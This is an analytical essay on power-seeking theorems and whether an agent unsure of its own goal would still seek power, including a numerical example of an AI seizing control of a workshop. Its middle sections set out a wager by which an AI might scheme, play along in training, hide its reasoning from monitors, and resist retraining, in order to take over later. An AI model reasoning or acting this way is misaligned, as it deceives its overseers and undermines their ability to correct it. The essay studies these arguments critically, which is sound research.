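# Power-seeking by agents that are unsure of their own goals

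## Reward functions, power, and doubt about one's own goal

An artificial agent seeks power when it chooses actions that increase its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Examples include gathering money, avoiding shutdown and delaying an irreversible choice. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would have reason to do such things, since resources and survival help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Later researchers formalized it mathematically and proved that, in several settings, most of the goals an agent could have would make power worth seeking.

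Those theorems concern agents that know their own goals. An agent might instead be unsure which of several goals is its own, assign each a probability, and choose the action with the best expected outcome. Some writers think this doubt would have little effect on whether the agent seeks power, because power is useful whichever goal is the right one. Others think it would make the agent seek power less, because the agent cannot tell what it would use the power for. Still others expect such an agent to defer to people, who may know more about its goal than it does.

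### Rewards, values and credences

The theorems are usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), the model behind most reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent and its surroundings can be in, and a set of actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. In the video game Pac-Man, a state consists of where the player and the ghosts are and which dots remain. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in this literature it represents a goal. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state.

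The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 when γ = 0.9, and 2 when γ = 0.5. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted total the agent can achieve starting from that state.

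"Expect" here refers to a weighted average. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of something worth 1 and a 10% chance of nothing, for example, has an expected utility of 0.9. The probabilities may be the agent's own degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. The textbook model, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* summarizes it, separates a credence function, which represents what the agent thinks the world is like, from a utility function, which represents what it wants. Evidence changes the credence function, but an agent that doubts its own goal is hard to fit into this model because it has credences about its own utility function.

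### POWER and the permutation theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin from an idea familiar in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can do by one goal. Averaging it over many reward functions should then measure how well placed the agent is for goals in general, and with two corrections this average is the quantity they call POWER:

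POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is a state, R is a reward function, V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the paper's small example, an agent can enter a shutdown state, which has no exit, or one of two rooms, each containing two further states. In the right-hand room it can stay in either state. In the left-hand room it can stay in one, but can visit the other only by leaving and coming back. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once shut down, the agent receives only the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. In the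 right-hand room it can stay in the better of the two states, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3, so that room's POWER is 2/3. The left-hand room's POWER falls between them, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because if the better reward is in the state where the agent can't stay, the agent can collect it only every other step.

These figures depend on the distribution. If all the probability is on a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown becomes the state with the most POWER. To say that the right-hand room "really" offers more, Turner and colleagues need a claim that does not depend on choosing a particular distribution. They get one by considering every way to shuffle which states receive which rewards. They prove that if the options open after one action include a relabelled copy of the options open after another, then at least as many shuffles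 of any reward function make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. The two actions must also lead to regions that the agent can reach in no other way. The proof pairs reward functions. Whenever one favours the smaller set of options, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces another that favours the larger set, and no two reward functions share the same partner. A similar pairing shows that the state with more options has more POWER under at least half of the shuffles of any distribution.

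Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and must end up shut down, in state A, or in state B. The rewards for these outcomes are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible assignments. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. If there were ninety-nine places to end up besides shutdown, and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in one of every hundred assignments. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in larger sets of long-run loops, and so tend to avoid any single inescapable state. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of loops. Most reward functions defined over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to its usual score.

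"Most" here counts every shuffle equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling. The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Even in this framework, seeking POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very large gains can raise it, whereas the claim about most reward functions is closer to one about a median. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which moving toward higher POWER is a detour for the majority. In May 2023 Turner added a harsher note to his blog post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", saying it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions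 do in training.

### Power in decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces states and discounted rewards with a decision tree, a finite diagram of choices, chance events and at least three possible final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, and so determines a lottery, which gives a probability for every outcome. The agent has a utility for each outcome and picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility. In this model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

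Tarsney represents ignorance about what an agent wants with a "random agent", whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping utilities among outcomes does not change the probability of an assignment. It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions. And it gives probability zero to complete indifference, since an agent with no preference among outcomes hardly has a goal. He also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change.

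Positions can then be ranked by power in two ways. Under inclusion, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it can never do worse there and, for some utility functions, one of the extra lotteries is strictly the best. Interiority is a stricter ranking, which requires the less powerful position's set of lotteries to lie inside the other's with room in every direction. An agent in the more powerful position can then always take the best lottery from the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. So a random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. It will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there, provided the risk is small enough.

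Survival fits this pattern, with some idealization. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But real choices nearly always rule something out, and then neither inclusion nor interiority applies. Tarsney loosens both conditions by allowing outcomes to be swapped, much as in the MDP theorems. Under the looser version of interiority, the agent is still more likely to choose the more powerful option.

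Tarsney also proves a limit to this loosening, which is that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. An example with three outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent may rule out any one outcome and then faces even odds on the other two. In the second, it may pick a favourite, which gets probability 3/5, while the other two get 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for two of the outcomes and 0 for the third, gets 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which position is "more powerful" therefore depends on the kind of agent choosing, which the three conditions do not settle. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict rather little in a crowded world where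 no agent can hope to dominate. It predicts more where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because few alternatives can compete with that.

### How much the theorems predict

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He distinguishes the claim that having resources would help an agent from the claim that pursuing them would be rational, and the first can be true when the second is false. He remarks that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he is not going to spend his life trying to become one. The second claim is the one that matters for predicting behaviour, and it depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to fail and what else the agent could be doing.

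He then samples an agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds three biases: toward acts that leave less to luck, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias toward survival or resources as such. Gallow's earlier draft of the same paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. The agent may take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, and if it survives it faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably pull it.

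Gallow and Tarsney differ partly in what they let the agent care about. Gallow's agent can have desires about its own choices and about how an outcome came about, so getting the same thing by two routes counts as two different outcomes. No two acts then lead to the same lotteries, and Tarsney's inclusion relation never applies. If an agent cares only about the end product, inclusion can apply, and so can the argument built on it. Gallow also finds that random desires are as likely to favour either of two complete plans, but this does not refute convergence about first steps. A commenter on the draft sketched a long decision problem in which technology and resources give an agent more control later on, and expected most random desires to favour getting them early. Gallow replied that two biases pull in opposite directions in such a case, because more plans may start with the power-seeking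 step but those plans leave more to chance, and that he did not know which was stronger. The commenter answered that one could fix the number of actions and remove chance, so that neither bias applied. The commenter added that Gallow's result can hold for every pair of plans while nearly all of the best plans begin with, say, an improvement in technology. The commenter is right about this last point, but the sketch does not prove convergence about first steps.

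Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall well short of justifying the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He notes that money would further many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To justify the fear, one would have to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that they prefer to keep their options open.

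Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except, for instance, count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it, so adding Dreamland would be an absurdly easy remedy for the danger. A defender can answer that any sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, but this concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about how it will behave, or about how easily training could have produced a different agent. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not avoid the reverse preference by luck.

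These are good objections to treating the share of permutations as a forecast, but they don't affect the theorems' mathematical validity. They are also much weaker against an argument that starts with a short list of definite goals and derives the best action under each.

### Whose uncertainty?

All of these results use a probability distribution over goals that represents the uncertainty of someone observing the agent from outside. Turner and colleagues introduce theirs as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", and Gallow asks the reader to think of his as "our probability distribution over Sia's desires", where Sia is an imaginary superintelligence. Tarsney's random agent is random only to those who must predict it, since the agent has a utility function and acts on it without hesitation. Thorstad's restatement of POWER is slightly misleading on this point because it describes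 agents as having credences over reward functions. His criticisms do not depend on that wording, but it could easily lead a reader to think that the theorems already describe agents that are unsure of their own goals.

The two cases differ in what happens when someone learns which goal an agent has. If an outside observer who only watches learns it, the observer's forecast improves but the agent acts exactly as before. An agent that learns its own goal may change its plans.

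POWER also differs from an uncertain agent's decision in the order of maximizing and averaging. POWER is computed by finding the best the agent could do under each reward function and then averaging the results, so each reward function gets its own optimal plan. An agent that must act while unsure of its goal averages each plan's value over the candidate goals and then picks the plan with the highest average. That average can never exceed the first figure, because one plan has to serve all the goals. An agent that never learns its goal can do no better than this, but one that may learn it can do better by leaving part of its plan open. So a high POWER score does not by itself give an uncertain agent a reason to go where the score is high.

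LessWrong's *value learning* traces the idea of putting the distribution inside the agent to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, rather than the single one a designer would normally supply at the start, with a probability for each that depends on the agent's interactions so far. He wanted the agent to come to act on human goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a related game in which the AI does not know its objective at first and a human communicates it later.

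A probability distribution over goals also needs a different justification when it represents the agent's own uncertainty rather than an outside observer's. An observer who knows nothing about an agent has some excuse for treating all permutations of a goal as equally likely. But the agent's credence is a fact about the agent. It may heavily favor some goals or cover only two or three, and an observer's ignorance is no reason to assume it is symmetric.

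### What "its own goal" can mean

An agent's doubt about its goal makes sense only if there is something for the agent to be right or wrong about, and the literature contains more than one proposal for what that is.

An agent may be unsure about the reward function used to train it, meaning what its developers or their automated grader actually rewarded. But a system need not aim at what its training rewarded. Turner describes a scenario in which agents rewarded for completing tasks learn to pursue other objectives, such as staying alive and gaining resources, because these went along with success in training. An agent with a settled learned objective might know nothing about its old reward function and still have no doubt that affects its choices. Ignorance about the training signal affects what an agent does only if the agent is trying to satisfy that signal or treats it as evidence about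 its own goal.

"Its own goal" may also mean what the agent will pursue later. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a speculative post from 2026, treats knowing one's goals as being able to predict one's own future behaviour. An AI system might fail at this because it has not yet met the situations that would bring the behaviour out. For example, it might have a secret loyalty that a password activates, and not know about it until it sees the password. The post compares this to a person who suspects that they will want children one day and may freeze their eggs now to keep the possibility open. The comparison works because that person cares today about what they will want later, but an agent may not. If it expects some future event to replace its goals with ones it now rejects, its current goals give it reason to prevent the change. Gallow's bias toward keeping one's desires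 is of this kind. An agent's forecast about its later goals amounts to doubt about its own goal only if it counts those later goals as its own.

The third meaning is what the agent would endorse on reflection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) discusses uncertainty about values in humans and artificial agents, and finds an early description of it in a 1936 work by John Dewey and James Tufts. They distinguished someone who knows what is right but struggles to do it from someone who does not yet know how to reconcile the things they value. The second person needs to think the values through, and more willpower would not help. An agent in the second position could have a complete record of its training and a perfect forecast of its behaviour, and still be unsure what it would endorse.

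How the doubt could be resolved depends on which of these meanings applies. A training log might settle what the reward function was, and experiments on the agent's behaviour might reveal what it will pursue, but only reflection or an argument would show the agent what it would endorse. The meaning also affects whether the agent or the people around it are likely to know more. Developers may well have better evidence than the agent about the training signal, but it is much less obvious that they have better evidence about where the agent's reflection would lead.

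### A running example

An invented example with numbers makes the disagreement about uncertain agents easier to follow. An AI system runs a workshop that can make three products, A, B and C. It has three candidate goals, one for each product, and gives each goal a credence of 1/3. Each goal assigns a value of 1 to devoting the workshop to its own product and 0 to devoting it to either of the others. Delay does not affect these values, and equal gains under different goals count equally.

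The system can either settle or acquire. If it settles, the workshop stays under its present management and produces a mixed output worth 0.4 under every candidate goal. If it acquires, it tries to take control of the workshop. The attempt has a 10% chance of failing, which would leave an outcome worth 0 under every goal. If the attempt succeeds, the system can devote the workshop to one product of its choice. The expected utility of each option under each goal is as follows.

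| | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | If the goal is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Acquire, then make A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Acquire, then make B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Acquire, then make C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A system that knows its goal is A expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 from acquiring control and making A, against 0.4 from settling, so it acquires control. It would do so at any risk of failure below 60%. The same is true if it knows its goal is B or C. In this small example of instrumental convergence, an outside observer who thought the three goals equally likely could predict with certainty that the system would acquire control, without knowing which product the workshop would end up making.

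All three goals favour control in this example because of the numbers, 0.9 against 0.4. The example does not rely on counting states, so Dreamland does not undermine it. Tarsney's inclusion relation does not rank acquiring above settling either, because settling leads to a mixed output that the system cannot produce once it has taken over. A system in doubt has the same table but does not know which column is its own, and the value of control to it depends on whether it will find out before it has to choose a product.

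## The view that doubt about its goal leaves an agent seeking power

Some writers expect an agent that is unsure of its goal to seek power anyway, because most long-term goals share the same first steps, and the agent can take those steps before it has worked out which goal they serve.

### The wager

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, which Alexa Pan posted in December 2025, contains a direct version of this argument. It concerns scheming, or performing well in training as a way of gaining power later. Pan argues that an AI system could scheme without knowing that it has a goal its developers would reject, as long as it has some credence that it does. The system could reason that, if it has such a goal, it would be "incredibly useful to me to get selected and deployed and gain power", while "in other worlds, nothing I do matters". It would then play along with its training,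 just as a system sure of its bad goal would.

Pan adds that knowing its goal would not help a schemer much at this stage. Thinking about the goal could even hurt it if training penalizes slow answers or if people monitor its reasoning. The schemer might therefore put off working out its goal until it was well into an attempt to take over.

The post does not state the wager as an inequality, but it is easy to write one. Let p be the agent's credence that it has a goal for which power is useful. Let G be what it gains by seeking power if it has such a goal, after allowing for the chance of failure, and let C be what it loses by seeking power if it does not. Seeking power has the higher expected utility when

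p × G > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (G + C). Suppose p is 0.1 and G is 100. If C is 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.9, so the agent seeks power, and it would do so at any credence above about 1%. If C is 20, the right side rises to 18 and the agent leaves power alone. It would need a credence above one in six to change its mind. If C is zero, any credence at all will do, and this is the case that "nothing I do matters" describes.

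Philosophers have debated a similar case in ethics, that of nihilism, the theory that no action is better or worse than any other. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that a person deciding which theory to act on should consider each theory's probability and its disparity, the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. Nihilism has no disparity, so the person can set it aside however probable it is. *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) objects that the principle behind this argument leads to cycles of preference, and that nihilism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to take expected values over moral theories. If nihilism assigns no values at all, the weighted average can't be calculated because one of the values is missing. A candidate goal that gives every option the same value doesn't cause this problem. It adds the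 same amount to each option's expected value, so it doesn't change their order, which is all the wager requires.

The argument is weakest in its claim that C is close to zero. An AI system without a long-term goal may still care about doing its present task well or about being honest with its users. To cover this, Pan offers a second version of the "other worlds" clause, in which doing well in training still looks good. That is plausible for the first steps, since a system with harmless goals would also want to do well in training. But Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that even these steps have a drawback. A schemer has to reason about its long-term plans and look out for chances to escape, which may hurt its performance, and developers could increase this effect by putting it under time pressure.

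Sabotage or a takeover would do far more harm if the system turned out to be just what its developers intended, because it would be doing something terrible by its own standards. If C and G are both 100, the system needs a credence above one half before the attempt is worth making. A system with a credence of 0.1 could therefore have reason to sit quietly through training and reason not to take over afterwards. This is compatible with Tarsney's view of agents that know their goals. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most of them unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. Both conditions may hold for an agent that thinks its goal is probably a modest one. A small credence could still justify the attempt if G were enormous, but how large G can be depends on how one compares gains under different goals.

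The agent's doubt may not last, either. A system that notices itself gaming its training might conclude that a well-behaved system would never do this, which would raise p and strengthen the wager. Pan finds this plausible but thinks it might not happen, because separate copies of a system may have no memory of what the others did and because a minor offence is weak evidence of a willingness to take over.

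### Power for an unknown purpose

Carlsmith observes that many people pursue power, or avoid committing themselves, with only a vague idea of what they would do with the power or the freedom. He imagines an AI system that likewise does not yet know what it values but thinks that "whatever it is, I will probably do better to bide my time". Meanwhile, it would try to keep training from modifying it, and it would watch for chances to gain freedom and resources.

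Carlsmith then argues that this is mostly a familiar case. The system may be uncertain about its goals and want power for its option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open in case it learns something before choosing. He puts this under the standard account of scheming, in which a system performs well in training to protect its goals and pursue them later. Or the system may value power for its own sake. It will then seek power only because it has that particular goal, so the case no longer shows that many different goals lead to the same behaviour. He allows that a system's motives might be too unclear to sort into these two kinds, as people's often are, but he worries that this idea anthropomorphizes AI and doubts that it adds anything new.

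The distinction matters because the wager is less general than it sounds. If the system wants power for its option value, how much it wants power depends on how likely it is to learn something before it has to use that power. If it values power for its own sake, its doubt about everything else is irrelevant.

Carlsmith also considers whether a system that does not know its goals would mind less if training changed them. He sees no strong case for this, since training would still be changing its goals, whatever they are. He compares the system to a person who is unsure about morality and faces brainwashing. The comparison is convincing if the system's goal is whatever it would endorse on reflection, because brainwashing would corrupt that reflection, but less so if the system regards its training as evidence about its goal. Further training might then seem more like teaching than brainwashing,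 and the system would have less reason to resist.

### The average of the candidate goals

There is also a mathematical route to the same view. Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. If f(s) is this discounted number of visits to state s, the policy's value under a reward function R is the sum of f(s) × R(s) over all states. Their paper concerns agents with a known reward function, but the extension to an agent in doubt takes one line. Suppose the agent has credence c₁ in R₁, c₂ in R₂ and so on. The expected value of a policy is then

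c₁ Σ f(s) R₁(s) + c₂ Σ f(s) R₂(s) + ... = Σ f(s) × [ c₁R₁(s) + c₂R₂(s) + ... ]

The expression in square brackets is the average reward function, the credence-weighted mean of the candidates. It assigns one number to each state, so it is itself a reward function. If an agent will never learn anything about its goal, and its candidates all share one discount factor, it therefore acts exactly like an agent that is certain its goal is the average. Turner and colleagues state that their key results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. So wherever the theorems imply that most shuffles of a reward function favour staying on, they also imply that most shuffles of the average do.

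Shuffling the average is the same as shuffling every candidate goal in the same way while the credences stay the same. This fits a broader result by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which does not require the agent to be optimal. They call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of its inputs turns every case in which it prefers the first set into a case in which it prefers the second. They prove that, for any input to such a rule, at least as many rearrangements of that input make the rule prefer the second set as make it prefer the first.

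In their illustration, Pac-Man chooses among death, a cherry and an apple. He survives under four of the six possible orderings of the three utilities, just as an agent with two alternatives to shutdown stayed on. The result also covers much cruder rules. One ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random, and another takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The result does not cover a rule that always chooses death, because changing that rule's inputs never changes its choice.

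An agent that maximizes expected utility over its credences about its goal is retargetable in the same way as an agent with one goal. If death has the highest average utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in every candidate goal gives the cherry the highest average. A theorem in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* establishes such tendencies for decision rules that depend on expected utility.

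The same argument nearly works in Tarsney's decision trees. Suppose someone draws two utility functions independently at random, in line with his three conditions, and an agent has fixed credences in them. Swapping two outcomes in both functions swaps them in the credence-weighted average without changing any probabilities, so the average meets his symmetry condition. The average also has some chance of falling in any given region, because both functions may fall close to the same point there, and their average would then be close to it too.

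The remaining condition, that complete indifference has probability zero, can fail when the agent averages its candidate goals. Suppose one candidate gives utility 1 to the first of three outcomes and 0 to the others, while the other candidate gives 0 to the first and 1 to the others. With equal credences, every outcome then has an average utility of 1/2. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution that puts a lump of probability on such functions, but a smooth distribution, with no lumps, rules out exact cancellation. If the distribution is smooth, an agent in permanent doubt is just another random agent, and it is still more likely to choose a position that offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Only the direction of this tendency carries over, because averaging tends to bring the utilities of different outcomes closer together, so the agent may have less to gain from power than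 an agent with one goal.

### What the theorems leave open

A result about most shuffles of an average does not establish which outcome is best under any particular average. Suppose an agent will end up with one of three outcomes: shutdown, state A or state B. It has equal credence in two goals, and A is the best outcome under one goal while B is the best under the other.

| | Shut down | State A | State B |
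|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Goal B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent sure of either goal would stay on, but the agent in doubt shuts down. The theorem still holds here, because staying on is best in two of the three ways to place the 2 among the columns. But the agent has the arrangement in the table, where shutting down is best. This is an example of Thorstad's objection to shuffling rewards. He notes that an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, because it maximizes its own values and not shuffled versions of them.

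Doubt about the goal strengthens his objection. When the candidate goals favor different uses of power but shutdown is tolerable under all of them, averaging lowers the value of the disputed outcomes and leaves the value of shutdown unchanged. There is no reason to treat an average formed this way as a random pick from its shuffles, the goals made by reassigning its values among the outcomes.

In their theorems, Turner and colleagues compare the number of shuffles that strictly favour one action with the number that strictly favour the other. If the average is completely flat, both numbers are zero, and the claim that one is at least as large as the other is true but useless. An agent with equal credence in wanting as many paperclips as possible and in wanting as few as possible might have a flat average, since whatever it gains under one goal it loses under the other.

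### Agreement on a plan and agreement on a position

Without the theorems, the fact that every candidate goal favours seeking power is not always enough to show that the agent should seek it. It is enough if the same complete plan, from the first step to the last, is best under every goal, because that plan then also has the highest weighted average. But if the best plans for the different goals share only the step of getting into a powerful position and differ after that, another plan may have a higher average.

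The workshop example is of the latter kind. Under each of its three goals, acquiring control and making the right product is worth 0.9, and settling is worth 0.4. A system that must choose a product without learning its goal has a one in three chance of choosing correctly, so acquiring control and making A is worth (0.9 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.3, and the same is true for B and C. The system therefore settles for 0.4, although under every candidate goal it would have done better to take control and make the right product.

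The wager has the same problem, though it is hard to see when the gain is written simply as G. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that it has some long-term goal, spread evenly over ten goals that each need a different use of power. The right use is worth 100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and C is 2. If the agent will know its goal by the time it has power, it compares 0.1 × 100 = 10 with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and goes ahead. If it will never know, it can serve only one of the ten goals, so the 10 falls to 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than 1.8, and it has no reason to go ahead. Pan's case is therefore strongest for steps that all ten goals share, such as passing training, and those steps are worth taking only if the agent can do something useful afterwards.

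An agent unsure of its goal does at least as well with more power if that power leaves every earlier option open. Tarsney's inclusion result holds for any utility function, so it also holds for an average of the ones the agent might have. But the result doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose the workshop system could, once in control, reproduce the mixed output it would have got by settling. Acquiring power would then be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.4 from settling. The system would settle if there were any risk of failure, and would be indifferent if there were none.

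### Hedging

So far the system has had to devote the whole workshop to one product. Suppose instead that it can divide the workshop, and that a share's value under the matching goal is the square root of the share. The first units of a product then add more value than later ones, which economists call diminishing returns. The whole workshop is still worth 1, but a third of it is worth about 0.58, the square root of 1/3. The 10% risk of failure reduces that to about 0.52.

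| | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | If the goal is C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Acquire, then make only A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Acquire, then make all three equally | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The system now takes control, even though it never learns anything about its goal. The equal split is not the best plan under any of the three goals, but it is better than settling under all of them. Without hedging, the same position was better under all three goals, but no complete plan was better than settling under all three.

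Equal credences are the hardest case for this argument. If the system's credences were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would do best to give each product a share of the workshop proportional to the square of its credence, so the likeliest product would get nearly four fifths. Acquiring control would then be worth about 0.61. Adding more equally likely goals lowers the value of control. With five products, and settling still worth 0.4, the system only just prefers control, and with six it settles, because an equal split is then worth about 0.37.

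Even when hedging succeeds, the system is more cautious than one that knows its goal. It takes control only if the risk of failure is below about 31%, compared with 60% for a system that is certain. Pan similarly expects that an AI system that merely suspects it has a long-term goal would seek power to keep its options open, but that one that knew the goal might do so more aggressively.

How often the system can hedge depends on the goals. If value rises in direct proportion to the share, a third of the workshop has a third of the value, and the equal split brings the system back to 0.3. Goals such as making as many paperclips as possible may be like this. Other goals rule out taking control at all, so no later division can satisfy them. Suppose the system has some credence in a fourth goal, to leave the workshop's management in place, which assigns 1 to settling and 0 to acquiring. The system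 divides the rest of its credence equally among A, B and C. It gains 0.12 by hedging if its goal is one of those three, but loses 1 by acquiring if its goal is the fourth. By the wager's inequality, a credence of 11% in the fourth goal is enough to make it settle.

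## The view that averaging over goals weakens the pull toward power

An agent that will never learn its goal acts on the average of its candidate goals. Its options usually differ less in value under that average than under any single candidate, so the agent gains less from being free to choose among them and should be willing to give up less for power.

### One plan for several goals

The equivalence between an agent in permanent doubt and an agent with the average goal is a standard tool in research on inferring goals from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gave an early version, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalizes it to problems with continuous states and actions.

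Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, reach the same result as a limiting case. In their model, a human tells an assistant its true reward function at some random time, and the assistant can learn nothing about it before then. The assistant's expected value is the reward it collects while waiting, measured by the average reward function, plus the POWER of the state it is in when it learns the true one, discounted for the delay. They conclude that as the expected wait grows without limit, the assistant "cannot do better than maximizing" the average reward function. Strictly, the chance of learning early must also approach zero. An assistant with an even chance of learning its reward function at the next step, and otherwise only in the distant future, has a very long expected wait but still has good reason to prepare.

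How much the agent loses by having to serve the average follows from a short inequality. Let Vᵢ(π) be the value of plan π under candidate goal i, let Vᵢ* be the best value that any plan achieves under that goal, and let cᵢ be the agent's credence in it. Then

max over π of [ c₁V₁(π) + c₂V₂(π) + ... ] ≤ c₁V₁* + c₂V₂* + ...

The left side is the best average value an agent can achieve if it never learns its goal, and the right side is the average of what it could achieve if it knew its goal. Under each goal, no plan does better than the best plan for that goal, so Vᵢ(π) ≤ Vᵢ* for every plan π. Multiplying each of these inequalities by the credence in its goal and adding them up shows that every plan's average value is at most the right side. This includes the plan with the highest average, which gives the left side.

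The difference between the two sides is a sum of shortfalls, cᵢ × (Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π)), none of which can be negative. The sum is therefore zero only if every term is zero, which means that a single plan is optimal under every goal to which the agent gives any credence. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this average shortfall the Bayesian regret. They use it to choose the settings in which a human expert demonstrates a task to a learner. They look for settings where even the learner's best plan has a large regret, because the learner has the most left to learn there. They prove that if the regret is zero in every available setting, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them.

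Uncertainty about its goals affects an agent's pull toward power when the modest alternative leaves it nothing to decide. If the agent settles for a fixed outcome, it has only one plan, so it can't lose anything by choosing the wrong one. A powerful position offers many plans, and the agent must pick one without knowing which is right. The pull toward power is then the average pull on agents that know their goals, minus the regret of the best plan that uses the power.

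In the workshop example, the pull toward power is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for a system that knows its goal. A system that will never learn its goal has a regret of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which lowers the pull to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it settles. It would still settle if a takeover were certain to succeed, because control would then be worth 1/3, which is less than 0.4. At the original 0.9 chance of success, it starts to prefer control only once its credence in a single product passes 4/9, or about 44%.

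The subtraction doesn't always favour restraint, because an agent that already has choices can also have regret in its present position. Suppose the system can make only A or B, but could spend resources to gain the ability to make a blend worth 0.8 under both goals. If it knows that its goal is A, the blend is useless. If it has equal credence in A and B, the blend raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.8. Uncertainty makes this kind of power more attractive because the new option is a compromise between the two goals.

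### How fast the stakes shrink

Another invented case shows how much the number of candidate goals can matter. An agent can either pay to choose among ten outcomes or pay nothing and receive one at random. Every candidate goal assigns each outcome a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, on a scale common to all the goals.

If the agent has one known goal, the best of its ten outcomes is worth 10/11 on average, or about 0.91. A random outcome is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent gains about 0.41 by choosing.

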